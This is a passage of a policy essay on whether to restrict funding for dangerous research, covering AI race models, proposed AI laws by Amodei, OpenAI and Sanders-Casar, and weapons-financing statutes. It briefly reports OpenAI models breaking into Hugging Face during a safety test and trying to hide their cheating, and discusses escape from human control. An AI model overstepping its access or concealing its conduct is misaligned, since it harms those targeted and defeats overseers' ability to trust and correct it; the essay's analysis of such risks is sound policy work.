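The 64% figure is too high if the funders' judgements are correlated. If all 20 relied on the same expert report and would make the same mistake, the chance would be 5%, the same as for one funder. If they formed five groups of four that each shared a judgement, it would be 23%. Real investors often hear the same advice and back the same companies. Amazon and Nvidia, for example, have both backed OpenAI and Anthropic. But when funders who think alike make a mistake, they all fund the harmful project at once. Shared enthusiasm can also make each more likely to be wrong. Bostrom,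 Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, note that with enough optimism even a single actor is likely to start a harmful project.

A funder who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding better evidence. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how far such estimates typically miss. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, correctly argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects any group of actors, however they reason. But to make the correction, a funder would need to guess how many others had considered the same project, and investors seldom announce which projects they have turned down.

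Stuart Armstrong, then a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that the unilateralist's curse matters much in ordinary research. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes a scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The scientist should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets also depend on people who back ideas that most others think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters where society has no such protection, such as in experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous and in future AI. His distinction supports narrow limits, because it gives no reason to restrict funding for ordinary drug research.

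Another objection is that regulators can suffer from the same curse in reverse. If five agencies must all approve a good project, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, the chance that at least one refuses is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem and cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by giving the decision to one agency or to a majority. Under the same assumptions, if three of the five agencies had to refuse before the project stopped, the chance of a wrongful refusal would fall below 1%. Unlike the escape of a virus, a refusal can also be reversed, because the funder can apply again.

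Majority voting is harder to arrange between countries. Each country can set its own rules, so the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow a dangerous project, and the work may move to that country.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a broader historical objection. It lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the majority might have done more harm than good in the past. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists today feel much less pressure to conform than before the Enlightenment. The examples are also a poor match for dangerous research, because handwashing was very unlikely to start an epidemic.

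### Races between funded rivals

Private investors often fund several teams with the same goal, and a team that fears losing may skip safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

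A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowered its safety by a small amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to the team. Lowering safety would also make the team's own AI more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

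| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Chance of disaster if µ = 1 | Chance of disaster if µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 60% |

When µ is high, skill matters more and teams gain less by skimping on safety. Funders can do little about µ, but they can affect the number of teams and the enmity between them. An investor who finances a new developer adds a team. Large prizes can increase enmity, and Aguirre writes that companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion of annual output. Pay can have the same effect, since Anthropic's employees lose their voting stock if they leave for a rival. But Amazon and Nvidia own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit whichever company wins. Those stakes would lower enmity if the investors chose the safety level, but the developers choose it.

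In this model, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams have more information. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. Developers that advertise their progress to attract investors may therefore lead their rivals to take more risks.

The percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model counts only the first AI, whereas real developers release one product after another and can learn from small accidents. It also assumes that safety never helps a team win, although customers may prefer a product they can trust. A limit on private funding would not stop governments from racing. If careful firms obeyed the limit while careless ones found a way around it, the danger could grow.

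Supporters of limits can answer that fewer teams and less hostility between them still reduce the risk, even if some racing continues. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims. But mergers also concentrate power, and Aguirre lists the concentration of power in a few companies among the dangers of AGI. A limit that only shut out newcomers would likewise reduce the number of teams by concentrating power in the existing ones.

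### Risk without consent

A project can benefit society on average and still wrong the people it endangers. In the invented example with $60 billion of outside benefits, society expects to gain $19 billion, but the people who would die in the disaster may not be the ones who would benefit. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who can each start a project that would affect millions. Two of the three favour it, but almost everyone else thinks it would do more harm than good. A vote among the three would approve the project, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might be morally better to ask everyone affected.

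Aguirre makes the same argument about AGI. He thinks humanity as a whole should decide whether to build systems more capable than people, but investors and chief executives are making that decision instead. He says large majorities of the public want slower and more careful development.

Nobody can get eight billion people to agree to a risk, and a rule that required it would let one person block a vaccine. Societies usually settle for a weaker standard, in which an elected legislature decides which risks people may impose on each other. A law that allowed dangerous research after open debate would meet that standard, even if some people still objected. In most countries, the legislature has not voted on the risks of AGI.

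It is also unclear how much risk people would choose to accept. Bengio says the case for speeding up AI often comes from extremely rich individuals and technology lobbies. Yet Jones's model implies that poor people have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A family without clean water might accept a risk that a comfortable professional would refuse. But the family would need some assurance of sharing in the gains, and a private funder has no duty to provide that assurance.

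Some people worry more about giving governments the power to stop research than about the research itself. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies in "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?" that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. Its proposed ban would also stop governments themselves from building superintelligence. It argues that enforcement need not intrude much on ordinary people, because building the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. This argument about enforcement does not apply to small biology laboratories.

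Publicly funded research can also put people at risk without their consent, as it would if a virus escaped from a government laboratory. Voters can remove a government that funds reckless work, while a private fund answers mainly to its investors. But a virus can spread to other countries and infect people who have no say over either funder.

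## The view that the law should control the work and not the money

Some people think the law should regulate dangerous experiments and not the funding for them, because an escaped virus is equally dangerous whoever paid for the research. The government would license, inspect or forbid the work. This would also limit funding, because few investors would back a project that could not legally go ahead. Most recent proposals for AI legislation take this approach. They contain rules for developers but seldom any argument against controls on funding.

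### Why money makes a poor target

Money is interchangeable, which makes it hard to tell what a payment has bought. Suppose a laboratory has $6 million and wants to run two projects, a $6 million vaccine project and a $4 million attempt to make a virus more contagious. A foundation that dislikes the virus project gives the laboratory $4 million for the vaccine alone. The laboratory spends the whole gift on the vaccine, adds $2 million of its own, and puts its remaining $4 million into the virus project. The foundation's accounts would show only a grant for a vaccine, but without that grant the laboratory could not have afforded both projects.

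Payments for AI reveal just as little about the work they fund. Anthropic can use Broadcom's loan only to rent chips, but it can use the same chips to train a new model, answer customers' questions or test a model for dangerous behaviour. A lender that checked every instalment would still not know which of these it was paying for.

A funding rule would also have to define the research it covered. Once lawmakers had defined superintelligence in order to ban investment in it, for example, they could apply the definition to developers directly. The direct rule would also bind companies that pay for research from their own earnings.

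People who would rather monitor investment reply that a few large payments are easier to see than thousands of experiments. When OpenAI raised money in March 2026, the press reported how much each of its three largest investors had committed, but an official would have needed access to OpenAI's computers to learn what it was training.

The largest AI experiments are also fairly easy to find once an inspector is inside. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing and check whether their purpose is to make AI more capable. That would probably catch the training of a frontier model, though it could miss a small experiment that led to a better algorithm. A record of large payments would help an agency decide which companies to inspect, but the agency would still have to inspect them. Neither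 method works well for biology projects as small and cheap as the horsepox one.

Funding rules do have the advantage of applying earlier. When an official reviews a model just before training, the company has already hired its staff and ordered its computing power. A company with commitments as large as Anthropic's would press hard for permission. An official who acted when the company first looked for money would face less pressure, but would also know much less about what the company was going to build.

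### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic went public, its chief executive proposed controls on the work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up.

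Under the first principle, a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would check whether the model behaves as intended, whether people can monitor it, and whether its security is good enough, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A review at release could come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

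Second, government agencies or outside organisations they license would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, escape from human control and help with biological weapons. Officials could block a model's release, its internal use or its training. Anthropic had made a narrower proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares that proposal to aviation safety, with a government able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests.

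Third, independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei's model for this is bank supervision.

The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement, and that successor does the same. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later frontier models, probably with an exception for safety work. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes the proposed waiting period as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially". An agency could extend the period.

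A 90-day wait would allow about four generations of models a year, each built with the help of the one before, and a 60-day wait would allow six. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He is probably right if each generation is a large advance and the agency doesn't use its power to extend the wait. Much would also depend on what counted as "significantly more capable", since a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones.

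Under the last principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safety measures a company must have in place to cross each one. It could block any model that crossed a threshold without those measures, even if the model posed no immediate danger. Above a threshold, this would work much like a licence. Amodei prefers this approach to the cap on computing that Aguirre favours, but he proposes no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI notes.

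All five principles apply to frontier companies, and none gives investors a duty. Investors would feel the law mainly through delays and lost revenue.

The most damaging criticism comes from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict a model's dangers, so reviewing models one by one will fail. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. If they are right, access to the work would not be enough, because an inspector could watch a model being trained and still not know whether to stop it.

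Their argument supports a ban, or a slower pace with wide margins for error, rather than controls on funding, since an investor would know even less than the inspector. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours the slower pace. It defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or worldwide, and suggests that it may make sense to start with American rules before an international agreement.

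Companies could also learn to satisfy only the letter of the law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk assessments but can't see how to specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He adds that developers have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. An agency with the power to stop training could at least threaten to use it if a company's report was evasive.

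Hot Air objects that most people qualified to be evaluators come from a movement with close ties to Anthropic, so Anthropic's friends would supervise its competitors. Capture is a real danger, but lawmakers could reduce it by employing the evaluators themselves, which Amodei's outline allows, or by excluding anyone who has taken a developer's money.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams, he wrote that the company had so far supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests some willingness to make sacrifices,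 but a company can end a voluntary delay at any time.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, written with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the limits would change as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

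OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. If the model gives the successive pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*_N, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*). A model that gives every piece a probability of 1/9 has a perplexity of 9, equivalent to guessing among nine equally likely options.

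A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides the text. Suppose one company splits a passage into 100 pieces and its model has a perplexity of 9. A rival splits the same passage into 200 pieces, and its model assigns the whole passage the same probability. The rival's perplexity is 3, although the two models predict the passage equally well. A regulator could solve this by making every company use the same text and the same units.

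Other problems are harder to solve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

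InfoCom notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI wants common standards because caution can put a company at a disadvantage. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were being equally careful. The lack of an enforcer is therefore a large gap, because a rival that ignored the limits would gain the same advantage as before.

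### The Sanders-Casar ban

Sanders and Casar would ban the most capable AI systems altogether. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they unveiled in September 2026, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

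The first definition is unusually broad because it includes systems that only match people, which most writers would call AGI. The ban would therefore cover AGI as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes a ban on systems that exceed human ability, which on its own would leave human-level AI legal.

The bill would also pause the development of less capable but still advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore permanently ban one class of systems and require something close to a licence for the class below it.

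Anyone who broke or tried to get around these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

The sponsors justify the bill partly by pointing to the companies' promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their systems advanced faster than their safeguards. OpenAI did pause development later that month, although no law required it to.

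The definitions are the bill's weakest part. A programmer cannot tell from the summary how many tasks make "a broad range", or whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist in each field. American courts strike down criminal laws too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid, as the Supreme Court did in 2015 with part of a federal sentencing law.

Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, this could cover existing systems. For example, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. Casar hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI. To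 keep that promise, the law would have to specify how much deception triggers the ban.

Lawmakers could let the department publish tests in advance and prosecute only people who ignored the results. They could also set a threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, but thresholds go out of date. The EU's strictest rules on general-purpose AI start at 10²⁵ calculations, while Hot Air puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A law on funding would have the same trouble with definitions, and investors would have to apply them from outside the company.

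### Whether the ban would reach funders

The ban covers anyone who develops or deploys superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary does not mention financing. The provision most likely to apply to a funder is the penalty for trying to "circumvent" the ban or the pause. An investor who set up a foreign company so that an American developer could continue its work abroad might well be circumventing the pause, but on any ordinary reading a shareholder in the developer would not be.

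The summary does not mention aiding or conspiracy either, but federal law already has general rules on both. Someone who deliberately aids a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. Under the general conspiracy statute, people who agree to commit a federal crime face up to five years in prison once one of them has taken a step towards it. If Congress made it a crime to develop superintelligence and did not limit these rules, they could apply to a donor who gave $50 million expressly to build it.

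Most funders would be much harder to convict. A bank that lends money for chips can point to their many legal uses, and a shareholder who never discussed the research has not agreed to a crime. A developer that meant to break the law would also have good reason to make its plans sound harmless to investors. To hold these funders liable, Congress would have to make it a crime to finance banned research or require large investors to investigate what they were funding.

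Forced dissolution would cost shareholders money without convicting them of anything. A company that dissolves pays its creditors first, and the shareholders divide whatever is left. Anthropic's shareholders would probably get little back, because much of the company's value depends on models it could no longer sell. The threat of dissolution might persuade large investors to ask more questions before they invested, but limited liability would cap their losses.

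### What existing laws require of developers

Existing laws are much milder than these proposals. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all place duties on developers, but none requires a licence to train a model. A June 2026 discussion draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would add similar federal rules.

| Law or proposal | Developers covered | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
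|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Test the riskiest models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | No advance approval; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
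| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No advance approval; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, hire a licensed auditor, report serious incidents | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction |
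| Amodei's outline | Frontier companies | Assess risks before training, admit evaluators, wait before using a model to build its successor | An agency can block training, internal use or release |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Anyone who develops advanced AI | Submit plans, obtain approval before deployment | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI |

None of these laws and proposals imposes duties on people merely for investing in a developer. The EU Act comes closest to covering funders, because its definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A retailer that paid a laboratory to build a model and sold it under its own brand would have a provider's duties, but a venture fund that put the same money into the laboratory would not.

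The federal draft relies heavily on private auditors. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* explains that a federal centre would license them to check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This would remove one reason to be thorough, though auditors could still lose their licences.

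The draft's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would have to publish a report when it deployed a frontier model, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. If it spent years training a dangerous system without releasing anything, it would not even have to publish the report. Lawmakers could close this gap by counting the funds a developer had raised as well as its revenue. The government would then decide which developers to inspect partly on the basis of investment, but the duties would still fall on the developer.

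The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, which could displace much of what California and New York require. Amodei instead wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

### The cost of inspection and the odds in Congress

Inspecting AI research takes people and computing that governments and independent testers lack. Some testers told Axios in July that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that the computing needed for larger tests was becoming too expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to assess both safety and security practices at the leading companies, which would add to the work.

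The cost is small next to what developers spend. Obernolte's draft would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre from 2027 to 2029. That annual sum is 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. A shortage of skilled inspectors may be harder to fix, because the companies being inspected want to hire the same people. The draft would let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

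Smaller companies have a better reason to complain about cost. Hot Air claims that a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would set its threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, far below today's frontier, although Amodei said such rules would fall entirely or mainly on frontier companies. A higher threshold would spare small firms, but lawmakers would have to lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

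The Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and reported that President Trump resisted calls for more oversight. Even some people who fear superintelligence hesitate to support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Others object that China would continue its own work regardless. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, and the bill would make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy.

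Milder forms of review have some support in both parties. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley, would create a programme under the Secretary of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. The industry is not united against strict rules, since employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly backed the Sanders-Casar ban. But bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto any bill passed before he leaves office in January 2029, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. A law limiting investment would face the same obstacles, and investors would probably lobby against it too.

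## Where paying for research is already a crime

Some legislatures have already made it a crime to fund certain weapons, rejecting the view of defenders of private funders that payment is separate from whatever the research produces. In the United States, someone who knowingly pays for a biological weapon can go to prison for life, even if they do none of the laboratory work. In Belgium, a bank can commit a crime by lending to a company that makes cluster bombs, even if the company's home country allows their production.

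### A test of purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans germ weapons but has no list of forbidden germs or experiments. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, governments promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins unless a "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful" purpose justifies both the kind and the amount. A ban on the germs themselves would have hindered peaceful work, because a company that tests an anthrax vaccine needs anthrax.

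The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", as quoted in *Biological Weapons*, from the UN regional disarmament centre UNRCPD. This ban has no exception for peaceful purposes, because peaceful work such as making vaccines doesn't require weapons.

Because the treaty mentions quantities, outsiders can check more than a laboratory's own account of its aims. A laboratory may need only a few vials of a germ to test a vaccine, so it would struggle to explain why it held tonnes. But the treaty created no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining.

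The convention binds only governments and does not mention private money. The UN Security Council addressed both gaps in April 2004, mainly because it feared that terrorists would get hold of such weapons. Its *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid any "non-State actor" to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover people who attempt these acts, serve as accomplices, or "assist or finance them". A non-state actor is any person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term can cover a drug company as well as a terrorist cell.

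Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains that the resolution binds all UN members but that its effect depends on whether they carry it out. A funder commits a crime only under national law, not under the resolution itself, so a gap remains in any country that has not passed the necessary law.

In the resolution's preamble, the Security Council warns against hampering international cooperation for peaceful purposes, but adds that states should not use those purposes as a cover for spreading weapons. The resolution also leaves rights and duties under the Biological Weapons Convention unchanged, so the treaty's test of purpose still applies.

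### What an American prosecutor has to prove

Congress had already put the convention into American law in 1990. The main offence, in section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a germ, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". Paying for the staff and equipment is an obvious way to assist, though the section does not mention money.

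In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Congress made the offence easier to prove. The statute had excluded work for peaceful purposes from its definition of "for use as a weapon". The definition now covers developing or possessing a germ for any purpose other than prevention, protection, "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose. A prosecutor no longer needs evidence of a planned attack if the defendant had no acceptable reason for the work. Congress also created a lesser offence of possessing a germ of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies.

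A separate law on material support for terrorism, section 2339A, applies directly to money because the U.S. Code defines support to include currency, securities and financial services. A person commits the offence by providing any of these, or hiding their source or ownership, while "knowing or intending" that someone will use them to prepare or carry out one of a long list of crimes, including a breach of section 175. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, lists the material support laws among the most frequently prosecuted federal anti-terrorism statutes.

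Because section 2339A says "knowing or intending", a funder can be guilty without wanting the crime to succeed, which the general law on aiding a crime requires. A banker who knows that a client will spend a loan on a biological weapon is guilty even if the banker hates such weapons.

Section 2339B goes further by forbidding anyone to give money to a foreign group that the US government has designated as terrorist, if the giver knows of the designation or knows that the group engages in terrorism. The giver doesn't have to know how the group will spend the money. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups peaceful ways to settle disputes, partly because outside help can free a group's own resources for violence. The same reasoning applies to a foundation whose vaccine grant lets a laboratory spend its own money on a dangerous virus, although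 Congress has never extended the rule to laboratories.

Under this law, a bank that discovers it is holding a designated group's money must keep hold of it and report it to the Treasury. If the bank knowingly fails to do so, the penalty is $50,000 per violation or twice the sum involved, whichever is greater.

Nuclear weapons law restricts private work the most. Under *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* in the U.S. Code, no person inside or outside the United States may knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, or make, acquire or possess one, except in work that the government does or authorises. Congress added the wording on development in 2004. The law also gives American courts jurisdiction over some people who aid or conspire with an offender.

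Even this ban depends on purpose. The U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose "principal purpose" is use as a weapon or the development of one. The test applies to the device's purpose rather than the builder's, so an inventor who builds a bomb can't avoid the ban by saying it was for research. A company that builds a power reactor is outside the ban but needs a licence.

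| Offence | What the person does | What they must know or intend | Treatment of peaceful purposes | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, section 175(a) | Develops, makes or possesses a biological weapon, or assists a state or organisation to do so | Acts knowingly | Outside the offence, including genuine research | Up to life |
| Unjustified possession, section 175(b) | Possesses a germ, toxin or delivery system of an unjustified type or quantity | Knows that they possess it | Outside the offence if they reasonably justify the type and quantity | Up to 10 years |
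| Material support, section 2339A | Gives money, goods or services, or hides their source | Knows or intends that someone will use them for a listed crime | Outside the offence unless the work is itself a listed crime | Up to 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| Support for a designated group, section 2339B | Gives money, goods or services to the group | Knows that the group is designated or engages in terrorism | No general exemption | Up to 20 years, or life if someone dies |
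| Atomic weapons, section 2122 | Takes part in developing a weapon, or makes, acquires or possesses one | Acts knowingly | Outside the offence if the device's main purpose is not a weapon | 25 years to life |

### The same $5 million in three places

Suppose a foundation gives $5 million to a laboratory that is developing a vaccine and keeps samples of a deadly germ in quantities that suit the work. Both the treaty and section 175 protect work to prevent disease, so neither the laboratory nor the foundation has committed a weapons offence. If a technician later stole a sample and attacked someone with it, the foundation would still be innocent, because it did not know what the technician would do.

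Suppose an investor pays a private laboratory to do dangerous gain-of-function research. US policy defines this as research that makes a germ more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. The laboratory says it wants to help the country prepare for new strains. If that is true, the work is protective and counts as bona fide research, and the investor has not broken any of these laws. The investor may know that an escape could kill millions of people, but the offence in section 175 depends on purpose, and knowing that research is risky is not the same as knowing that it is for a weapon. Congress also stated in the 1990 law that nothing in it was "intended to restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research".

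But if the laboratory's defensive aim is a lie, its staff would be guilty of developing a weapon, and an investor who knew would be guilty of assisting them. American courts also treat people as knowing something if they believe it is very likely and deliberately avoid finding out. An investor who suspected the truth and told the laboratory never to put its plans in writing might therefore be guilty, but one who simply asked too few questions would probably not be.

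Under section 175b, anyone who sends a select agent (a germ or toxin on a federal list of the most dangerous ones) faces up to five years in prison if they had reasonable cause to believe that the recipient was not registered to have it. The section places no matching duty on funders, so an investor can send $5 million to a laboratory without asking whether it is registered.

In the last case, a donor gives $5 million to a group that the donor knows wants a biological weapon. If the donor also knows that the group will spend the money on the weapon, the payment is a crime under both section 175 and section 2339A, whether or not the donor shares the group's aims. The group does not have to build anything, because section 2339A covers money for preparation. A donor whose bank blocks the transfer may still be guilty of an attempt.

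The donor might claim that the money was for a clinic. Under section 2339A, a prosecutor would have to show that the donor knew or intended that the gift would help pay for the weapon, not just that the group wanted one. That could be difficult if the group kept honest-looking accounts. But if the government had designated the group as a foreign terrorist organisation, section 2339B would make the payment a crime even if every dollar went to the clinic.

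The payment for gain-of-function work may therefore be the most dangerous lawful payment of the three. It is lawful because weapons laws are meant to punish people who want a weapon or knowingly help someone who does, though some critics would call this a loophole. A laboratory accident during well-intentioned research could kill as many people as an attack, but weapons statutes contain few rules on laboratory safety.

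### Bans on investing in cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these don't go off at first and kill civilians years later. Belgium banned the weapons in 2006. The following year its parliament extended an existing ban on financing landmines to cover investment in the makers of cluster munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009). Belgium was the first country to do this, more than a year before governments signed the international treaty against the weapons.

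The Belgian law applies whatever the maker's purpose, unlike the biological weapons laws. An American arms company could make cluster munitions lawfully at home, and a Belgian bank would still break Belgian law by lending to it. Financing work can therefore be a crime even when the work is legal in the country where it is done.

The Dutch peace group PAX translates the law in Stop Explosive Investments' *Worldwide investments in cluster munitions* (2018). Financing covers loans, bank guarantees and buying a company's shares or bonds on one's own account. The government must publish a list of the makers, any company that owns more than half of a maker, and investment funds that hold securities in either. When a company appears on the list, anyone already financing it must stop as far as their contracts allow.

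The list matters because a bank may not know what all its clients make. In 2008, Luxembourg's bankers argued that a bank could never be completely sure that a client or transfer had no link to cluster munitions. The final law forbids only "knowingly" financing these weapons, and PAX worries that this word lets banks avoid checking. A public list would remove much of the difficulty, because a bank could no longer claim ignorance about a company on it.

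Belgium's list was due about a year after the law was published, but PAX found that more than ten years later no minister had published it. The Dutch financial regulator, by contrast, worked with the industry to produce a list that it updates regularly, and it investigates when a Dutch institution invests in a company on the list. Institutions must still do their own checks, because a maker can be missing from the list.

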